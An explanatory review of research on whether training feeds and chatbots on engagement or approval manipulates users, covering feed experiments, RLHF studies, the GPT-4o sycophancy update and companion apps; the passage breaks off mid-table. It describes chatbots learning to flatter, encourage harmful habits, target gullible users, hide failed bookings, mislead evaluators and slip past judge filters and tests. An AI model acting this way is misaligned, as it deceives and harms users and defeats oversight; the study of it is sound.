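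*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) showed that the content of a feed can affect feelings within days. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or opposition to democratic principles, and the extension moved these posts down for some people and up for others.

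Participants rated the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the ratings by more than two points, and seeing more lowered them by more than two points, each compared with people whose feeds were unchanged. The researchers equate this with about three years of change in the United States as a whole. The effect is clear for such a short treatment, but it is on feelings towards a group, and the researchers chose which posts to move, rather than X's own algorithm learning to do so.

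In another part of the 2020 project, Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election. They found that leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. Both effects are small compared with how much people normally differ from one another.

### What people thought and chose

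In most of the experiments, political opinions changed much less than users' feelings or the content of their feeds. After three months with a chronological feed, Guess and colleagues' participants showed no significant change in issue polarisation, dislike of the other party or political knowledge. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced what 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

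These results have two limits. People had used Facebook for years before the researchers altered their feeds, and three months may not undo an earlier influence. Meta had also introduced emergency measures around the election. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues argued that these measures had temporarily made the standard algorithm less likely to spread misinformation. Guess and colleagues had compared the chronological feed with that algorithm.

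Pushing people towards one-sided content in experiments has had little effect on their opinions either. Liu, Hu and colleagues, in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), built a site that looked like YouTube and offered real YouTube videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they made the recommendations more balanced or more slanted. The changes affected what people chose to watch but had no consistent effect on their views about policy. The exposure was brief, so the experiments are weaker evidence about the effects of years of use.

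The strongest evidence that a deployed feed changed opinions comes from X. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved some opinions to the right. Those who switched became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and about 7 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, favourably. Their party loyalties and their feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

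Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The researchers found a likely reason in the accounts that people followed. The algorithm showed more conservative posts, and some users began following conservative activists. These users kept following the activists after the algorithm was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. This could help explain why turning off Meta's algorithms in 2020 changed so little.

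Following a new account is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a change of taste, but it has other explanations. A person may have always wanted such posts and only now discovered who writes them. According to the 2021 blog post, introducing someone to a YouTube channel makes their later clicks easier to predict without changing what they want. People may also keep following an account because they never get round to unfollowing it.

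### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies shows a feed learning to change users' tastes in order to earn more reward later. In the X experiment, the algorithm may have promoted conservative posts because users reacted to them, and the change in opinion may have been a side effect. None of the experiments reports whether users became more predictable, which is the change Russell described. Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who say that recommendations polarise people. Russell's claim about what feeds had already done was too confident, given the evidence so far.

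Outside researchers have had no way to test whether feeds that optimise further ahead change people's tastes. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder posts on X without the company's permission, but an extension cannot retrain X's model with a different objective. Even the researchers who worked with Meta compared ways of ordering a feed and did not vary how far ahead the algorithm optimised. Companies can vary this, and YouTube has done so, but their papers report engagement and satisfaction, not whether people's tastes changed. The lack of positive results is therefore weak evidence against the effect.

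A platform could run the decisive experiment by randomly assigning users to one of three recommenders for a year. The first would maximise immediate reactions. The second would have the same inputs and network but count rewards over the following three months. The third would also count rewards over three months, but would score future recommendations with a fixed model of what each user liked at the start, so changing users' tastes would not raise its score. Each recommender would learn only from its own users, as YouTube's experimental versions already do. The platform would have to assign groups of friends together, because friends share posts with each other.

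Every month, all users would see a few posts drawn at random from the same pool. Their clicks on these posts would measure their tastes independently of what their usual recommender favoured. At the end of the year, everyone would get the same neutral feed for several weeks. If the second group's tastes had changed more than the others', and its members now clicked more often or more predictably on the neutral feed, the longer horizon would have produced users who were worth more to the platform.

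The researchers would then check how the second recommender had done it. A system that had learned to change its users should show posts that shift tastes even when they get fewer clicks at first, and should show them mainly to people whose tastes they shift. The third recommender should not give up early clicks in this way. This comparison stands in for the one with unchanging users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition.

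To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each, and more if they assign friends to the same group. Each group would be over 30 times the size of Piccardi and colleagues' whole experiment, but a tiny fraction of any major platform's users.

An experiment that might change people's tastes also needs safeguards. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that designers estimate the changes a recommender would cause before deploying it. A platform could use such estimates to stop a harmful version early. It could also restrict the test to music or cooking videos, where a changed taste does less damage than a changed political opinion. Participants would have to agree beforehand, and some who knew the study's purpose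 might resist recommendations they would otherwise have followed.

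## Experiments with language models trained on human ratings

The simulated hand described earlier, which appeared to hold an object by hovering between it and the camera, comes from work that OpenAI and DeepMind published in June 2017. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth.

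*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes a reward model that learned from people's choices between pairs of short clips. The researchers kept updating the model during training by requesting new comparisons where its predictions were least certain. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour, while the figure practised for the equivalent of about 70 hours. According to the paper, people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's experience. A mistake in those few judgements can therefore affect a lot of behaviour that nobody has looked at.

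A chatbot's mistakes can be much harder to see than the hand's trick, which was easy to spot from another angle. A chatbot may also have information about the person rating it. Researchers can study the effects directly because they can train a chatbot themselves, something outsiders cannot do with a social media feed.

### From ratings to flattery

Developers commonly train chatbots with reward models, and if raters like agreement, the reward model learns to reward it. Suppose raters compare two equally accurate answers and, 60% of the time, choose the one that agrees with the user. The standard reward model then gives agreement an extra $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ points. A chatbot trained only to maximise the score would agree every time, even though raters preferred agreement only 60% of the time.

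*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites studies from 2022 and 2023 in which language models tended to confirm users' beliefs, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. Those studies offer some evidence that training on human feedback contributes to it. It remains unclear how much comes from that training and how much from the text the models learned from beforehand.

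Many chatbots also let their users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These ratings cost the company nothing, and they arrive continuously. They also arrive one response at a time, so there is no second response to compare. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, can learn from such single ratings. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, write the quantity it minimises, averaged over all rated responses, as

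$$\text{loss} = 1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,(r - z)\big), \qquad r = \log \frac{\text{probability of the response now}}{\text{probability under the reference model}}$$

Here $f$ is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The reference model is usually the chatbot before this training, $z$ measures how far the chatbot has moved from it overall, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts.

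With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z = 0$, a response whose probability hasn't changed has a loss of 0.5. If the user liked it, making it 100 times more likely lowers the loss to 0.39. If the user disliked it, the same change raises the loss to 0.61. The loss doesn't depend on why the user liked or disliked the response, so training reinforces a comforting lie and a correct answer in the same way if both get a thumbs-up.

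### Four settings with simulated users

In November 2024, Williams and colleagues reported what happened when they repeatedly trained a chatbot on its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot responds to users in situations that another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has written.
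2. A model playing the user rates each response from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up examples, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.
4. The chatbot trains on these examples with KTO, and the updated version starts the next round.

The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They created about 128,000 starting situations in 28 sub-environments, which belonged to four broader settings.

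| Setting | Sub-environments | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | 4 | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool fails | To hide the failure or discourage the booking |
| Advice on risky acts | 8 | Is unsure whether to try something such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks |
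| Politics | 4 | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

In therapy conversations, the chatbot mostly gave sensible advice before training. After training, it told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medication from work to sell was only a temporary loan. The political chatbot was already fairly sycophantic before training and became more so.

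Users making bookings couldn't see the tool's error message, and they tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it asked for more details as though nothing had failed, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea, citing, for example, the weather in New York. Users rate the conversation before they arrive at the hotel, and proposals for hindsight feedback try to close this gap between the rating and the outcome.

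In the advice setting, the reward depends partly on what the user does next:

response → user tries the risky act → pleasant experience → higher rating later in the conversation

The researchers wrote the simulation so that the risky act turned out pleasantly, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Under this assumption, the chatbot greatly increased the share of users who went ahead with the act.

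These conversations had only one or two turns. The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated had to give up clicks early to earn more later, but a chatbot can win a good rating immediately by flattering or lying. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation over long conversations more effective.

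The researchers call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because most of it exploits the way people already give ratings. They thought "feedback tampering" better described deeper and more lasting changes, such as a change in someone's values. Each simulated user existed only for a short conversation, so the experiment could not have shown such a change.

Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) also became significantly more harmful after the same kind of training. The researchers spent less effort tuning the training process for these models, and they regard the measured harm as a lower bound.

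### Targeting two users in a hundred

Many people who ask a therapist about their drinking don't want encouragement to drink, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. The chatbot could use harmful means to get positive feedback from "gameable" users, whose background notes described them as gullible or dependent on it. The other users, described as independent, gave better ratings to sound advice.

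Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. A made-up calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 4. Encouraging everyone would change the average rating by

$$0.02 \times 4 - 0.98 \times 4 = -3.84$$

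If the chatbot can tell users apart and encourages only the gameable ones, the average rises by $0.02 \times 4 = 0.08$. A developer watching the average would barely notice the increase, although the gameable users would be getting dangerous advice.

The chatbot also learned to identify gameable users when the only difference in the background notes was that these users liked red and the others liked blue. It learned this faster than when the notes described gameable users as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may at first have made the model more careful.

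In another version, both kinds of user began the conversation identically, and the chatbot had to tell them apart as it went on. With equal numbers of each, 75% of its conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users were harmful. A chatbot that targets vulnerable people but sometimes misidentifies them will also harm other people.

Standard tests missed most of this behaviour. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. Another checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user says they like it. A third test counts toxic completions of unfinished sentences. Scores often stayed about the same even when the researchers had trained the model only on gameable users. With 2% gameable users, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original's.

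The harmful behaviour could still spread beyond the situations used in training. For instance, a chatbot trained to give risky advice consistently lied about bookings. The tests failed to detect the behaviour because they didn't include the cues that triggered it. An outside evaluator would have to guess those cues or get access to the training conversations.

The researchers also asked one trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before responding. It nearly always justified encouraging drug use as good for the user, and they saw only one case where the reasoning stopped it from giving this encouragement. These examples are weak evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone, because the researchers gave it an unusually forceful instruction to explain its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not match what determines its response.

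### Safety data and a judge that could veto

Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem by mixing examples of safe behaviour from two public datasets into each round of training. In some runs, these examples made up 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the chatbot's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved its scores on the public tests. A company relying on those scores could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

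The other remedy was to remove harmful conversations before training on them. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, could veto any conversation in which the chatbot behaved badly. The researchers gave it a simple instruction in one version and a list of principles in another. In a third version it scored harm on a five-point scale, and in a fourth the rejected conversations were used as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version consistently worked best.

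In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. If it says a trip may not be worthwhile because of the weather, the user might drop the request without hearing about the error, and the judge sees what looks like ordinary advice. The researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the tool's messages and that hiding errors was deceptive, but this made little difference.

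The therapy and political filters failed for another reason. They removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed. If the judge accepts mild encouragement and users reward it, each round can make encouragement slightly more common and slightly stronger. The judge would then have to reject a growing share of the conversations, and those that passed would be less and less typical of the chatbot's behaviour.

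*DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a more precise way to detect deception that leaves out facts or diverts attention from them. A judge that gives one overall verdict cannot identify which facts a response has distorted. Their system breaks the background information into separate facts and checks whether the response omits, distorts, evades or obscures each one. It outperformed the earlier text-based methods they tested. In the booking setting, the failed tool call would be one of those facts, so the system might have caught the omission. Cai and colleagues tested it only as a detector. If it were used as a filter during training, it might push a chatbot towards the kinds of deception the detector still missed.

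### What simulated ratings can establish

Language models produced all the ratings in these experiments, so the results, like those of the recommender simulations, give no estimate of how many real people would respond to manipulation as the simulated users did.

Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small minority of users whose feedback can be gamed. They point out that people already reward validation, give ratings before the consequences appear, and often cannot see what a chatbot has done. Releasing increasingly harmful therapy chatbots to real patients would also be expensive and unethical.

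The reply shows convincingly that gameable users exist, but not that a model would learn to identify them during training. In the simulation, every response received a score, and the researchers trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Real users rarely rate responses, and when they do, it may be for reasons unrelated to the response. If 2% of users are gameable and one conversation in a hundred gets a rating, only about two in every 10,000 conversations provide relevant evidence. A service with many millions of conversations would still collect thousands of examples, but a smaller one might not.

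Williams and colleagues also cited a second experiment, published two months earlier, in which real people had judged a chatbot's work.

### Real evaluators with a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to detect. They wanted correct answers, but the training reward was an automatic substitute for the approval of a person with limited time.

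In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments. They trained another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two models.

In the second task, a model wrote short programs. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they watched people check programs and found that they usually wrote two or three simple tests. They therefore set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the problem's two easiest tests, and 0 otherwise.

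Real people then evaluated the models before and after training. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. They didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Change in overall approval |
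|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models barely became more accurate. In the first row, evaluators were wrong on more than half of the questions, which is worse than chance. They didn't seem to be trying less hard. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and when checking programs they spent slightly longer on the trained version and wrote slightly more tests.

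The untrained reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on tests. Its incorrect programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote, while the untrained model's incorrect programs typically failed the first one.

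Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the substitute reward caused the problem, since the same training method worked with a better reward.

The deception here differs from the targeting in Williams and colleagues' experiment because a model trained on outside raters' judgements usually has no information about the person judging a given response. It can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, whereas a chatbot trained on its own users' ratings can use what they have told it. Williams and colleagues argue that outside raters should therefore be harder to deceive, and that Wen and colleagues' findings probably understate what could happen with users.

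### A dispute over shortened stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined Wen and colleagues' code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and cast doubt on the reading results. They found that the software had cut the passages short during training. The model received at most 482 tokens, or word fragments, of passages that averaged about 5,000, and the reward models received none of the passage text. When they checked the shortened passages with GPT-4o, it classified 86–88% as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

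A model in this position can't learn to answer correctly, and its reward model can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so the main thing training can still improve is how persuasive its arguments are. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and asking it to reason step by step. They gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed close to 50% in the original experiment. They conclude that the shortened passages and the uninformed reward model entirely caused the original problem.

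Chandna and colleagues' own check doesn't fully support that conclusion. They kept the newer model and step-by-step reasoning but restored the missing information problem. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so something besides the missing text must have contributed to the earlier fall. They also didn't repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether people would have found the newer model's wrong answers more convincing.

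*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who note that common training software shortens texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long article. But their evaluators had the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate.

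The programming result is less affected. The software shortened roughly a third of the problems and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the result depends on ten students and is only just statistically significant. The experiment shows that training on a poor substitute for human judgement can produce errors that real people miss, but it no longer gives much reason to think that a well-built training process would do so.

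This also weakens Williams and colleagues' use of it to support their simulations. Carroll worked on both the simulations and the critique. He and his co-authors still accept the general argument that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, of which OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known example.

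### Later tests of targeted manipulation

Work since 2024 has tested separate parts of the problem. Hillel and colleagues showed that if a company trains a model on user votes, a single user's votes can change what the model tells everyone. The effect extended to false factual claims, so user feedback can alter more than a chatbot's tone. In their study the user deliberately manipulates the chatbot, whereas Williams and colleagues studied chatbots that manipulate users.

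*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of targeting, examines customer service assistants that businesses give goals hidden from customers. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the business told it to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

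Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models in 540 everyday situations and collected 619,600 replies. They first recorded which of two options each model preferred, then made the other option the business's goal. Each customer mentioned one of four circumstances: anxiety, lack of money, lack of knowledge or having nobody to ask. In a matched message, the customer said the opposite.

Comparing the matched messages separates targeting from general pushiness. Suppose a hidden goal raises the share of replies that use the customer's finances as leverage from 2% to 20% when money is tight, and from 2% to 10% when it isn't. The targeting effect is then 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points. Across the nine open models, the measured effect was 10.4 points for lack of money and 6.7 for anxiety. The models exploited lack of knowledge slightly less than its opposite, and having nobody to ask made no difference.

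Of the 15 models, 14 promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to do so. Newer models were not always better. GPT-6.1-sol followed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, while the newest Gemini model in the study had targeting effects of around 20 points for both anxiety and lack of money. The difference suggests that developers can prevent much of this behaviour.

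None of these models learned the behaviour from customers' ratings during the study, because the business's instruction gave them the goal. The results show that many current models can turn a customer's personal disclosure into a sales argument as soon as they are given a reason to. When a model does this readily, training on ratings also has more of the behaviour to reinforce, although Jiang and colleagues didn't test that.

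Their attempts to detect the manipulation are also relevant to the failed filters. General-purpose models acting as judges averaged at most 62% accuracy in deciding whether a sales push exploited the customer's situation, where guessing would give 50%. Models trained specifically for the task reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% when they also saw the customer's message, but they did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training. A company using such a detector would therefore have to anticipate which customer vulnerabilities its chatbot might exploit.

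Jiang and colleagues measured what assistants wrote to invented customers, with one reply per conversation. For the effect on real people, they cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026), who gave advisers built on GPT-4o a hidden objective. The odds that participants would choose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but participants still rated the advisers as helpful. Training a chatbot on those ratings would have provided little signal that its advice was bad.

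## Chatbots in use that were tuned on approval and engagement

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had trained the update partly on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and withdrew it within days because the chatbot flattered people and encouraged harmful impulses. Five months earlier, Williams and colleagues had produced similar behaviour by training a small model on simulated users' approval.

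Other companies have rewarded chatbots for keeping people talking. A user's next message or visit serves as the rating, so users don't need to press a rating button.

### The GPT-4o update

The update changed GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users got by default. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model first learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or other models. It then goes through reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which measure, among other things, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written principles, and whether users like it.

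OpenAI combined several changes in the April update, including new ways of using feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the weights or describe the primary signal, but a made-up example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal has weight $w$ and user approval has the rest:

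$$\text{reward} = w \times \text{primary score} + (1 - w) \times \text{approval score}$$

A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. With a weight of $w = 0.7$ on the primary signal and $1 - w$ on approval, the frank answer wins by 0.71 to 0.62. If a change lowers $w$ by 0.05, the frank answer still wins, by about 0.70 to 0.64. Three such changes together lower $w$ to 0.55, and the flattering answer wins by 0.68 to 0.665. Engineers who tested the three changes one at a time would not have seen this reversal.

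OpenAI was more certain about the cause in its first account than in its second. It wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the release, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. By 2 May it described the thumbs data as one of several changes that may have contributed, and said the data had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

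The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. Results generally looked good in offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who received the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and several were more concerned about tone and style. The release checks included no test for sycophancy either. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

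The A/B test could not have served as an independent check on the thumbs signal. If a company trains a model to earn thumbs-ups and then judges it partly by counting them, a flattering model should pass. The offline tests did not depend on users' approval, but they were not designed to detect flattery, so only the expert testers gave any warning.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had decided the model was not behaving as expected. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and it says this removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

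Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception and similar issues as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an opt-in trial phase for users, and promised to give more weight to expert testers' judgement. It also said it would change how it uses feedback, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

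That last change would reduce the reward for flattery that pleases someone for a minute and embarrasses them a week later. But a chatbot rewarded for satisfaction over months can also gain by changing what satisfies its users, as the simulated recommenders did, or by making them depend on it. The size of this risk would depend on how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction, which its account does not explain.

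### Reports about daily return

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later investigation for *The New York Times*, alleges that return visits also influenced the decision to release the update. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers reportedly made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

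A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team then tried HH and found it too inclined to prolong conversations and too lavish with praise. Three employees said the team opened a discussion channel about the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway. The company has confirmed the general outline, including the testers' doubts and the reliance on positive signals from users, but its account does not mention users returning daily.

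If the employees are right, OpenAI selected at two stages, over different time spans. In training, it rewarded single responses that resembled ones users had liked. When choosing between finished versions, it favoured the one that brought people back the next day. The HH episode is a reported real example of the selection between copies that Krueger and colleagues simulated, though nobody has shown that the return visits came from a change in users. People may have come back because they enjoyed the praise.

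Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. GG was among "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written made the chatbot too sycophantic. The new thumbs signal was introduced in April, so it cannot have caused any sycophancy in GG. Some earlier use of feedback might have, since OpenAI describes thumbs data as a regular part of how it shapes its models, but so might something unrelated to ratings.

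The reporters identified almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine were admitted to hospital. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April. He had begun discussing suicide with the chatbot in March, so the April update cannot explain how those conversations began. These cases also cannot show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot, or what part engagement metrics played.

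OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to noticeably change the average rating if a new version made them worse.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

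Some return visits may come from people who are doing badly. Research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes for users. The researchers stress that this is a correlation, and heavy use could lead to loneliness or result from it. Either way, a company's count of daily visits does not distinguish struggling users from others.

### Rewarding replies that keep people talking

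Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends, partners or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), Chai Research, the company behind one of these apps, describes in detail how it rewarded engagement. Its stated aim is to build chatbots that keep users engaged and bring them back.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, on novels and other literature because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained a much smaller reward model on records of conversations in the app, without human raters. A reply counted as engaging if the user went on talking after it, and as a failure if the user pressed the button for a different reply.

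At each turn the chatbot produced four replies, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. The researchers tested three versions of the reward model on separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared them with a group whose chatbot had no reward model. Retention here means the share of users still using the app on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
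|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 100 users in every 1,000 had stayed without the reward model, about 130 would have stayed with the best version. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so all three versions probably increased retention. The version that most lengthened conversations increased retention the least, which suggests that keeping people in a conversation is partly different from making them want to return.

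This is the clearest evidence from a deployed chatbot that an engagement reward changes what users do, because the groups differed only in the reward model. But Irvine and colleagues used the reward score only to choose among replies the chatbot could already write, and did not change its parameters.

Choosing among replies can still make a rare behaviour common. Suppose one reply in ten ends on a cliffhanger, and the reward model always prefers cliffhangers. The chance that at least one of four replies has one is

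$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$$

The user would then see a cliffhanger in about a third of the replies instead of a tenth, or in 81% with 16 candidates. Irvine and colleagues tried 16 and got even longer conversations, but stayed with four because of the cost and delay.

The researchers did not examine how the chosen replies differed from the rejected ones. People may have stayed because the stories were better, because the chatbot flattered them, or because it made leaving awkward. The researchers treat conversation length as a sign of enjoyment, reasoning that people will talk for longer to a chatbot they find captivating. Their reward model covered only the next message or two, so it did not directly reward making users more dependent over a month, even though retention rose over that period.

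The company also planned to alternate between training the chatbot and training the reward model, using the latest conversations each time. The reward would then come from people whom earlier versions of the chatbot had already influenced. Kumar and colleagues expected real deployments to work this way.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A farewell is a good moment to test for pressure to stay, because the user has just shown that they want to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and farewells were more common in longer conversations.

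The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell from a fixed list, such as a remark that it was time to head out. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers classified the replies by hand.

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. None of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, used it. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

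De Freitas and colleagues regard these replies as a new kind of dark pattern, a term for designs that push people into choices they did not intend to make. On some websites, for example, the button for declining an offer reads "No, I like paying full price". The companion apps apply the pressure in conversation, where the chatbot can refer to the relationship the user thinks they have with it.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones modelled on the apps. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing either one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using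 such an app.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
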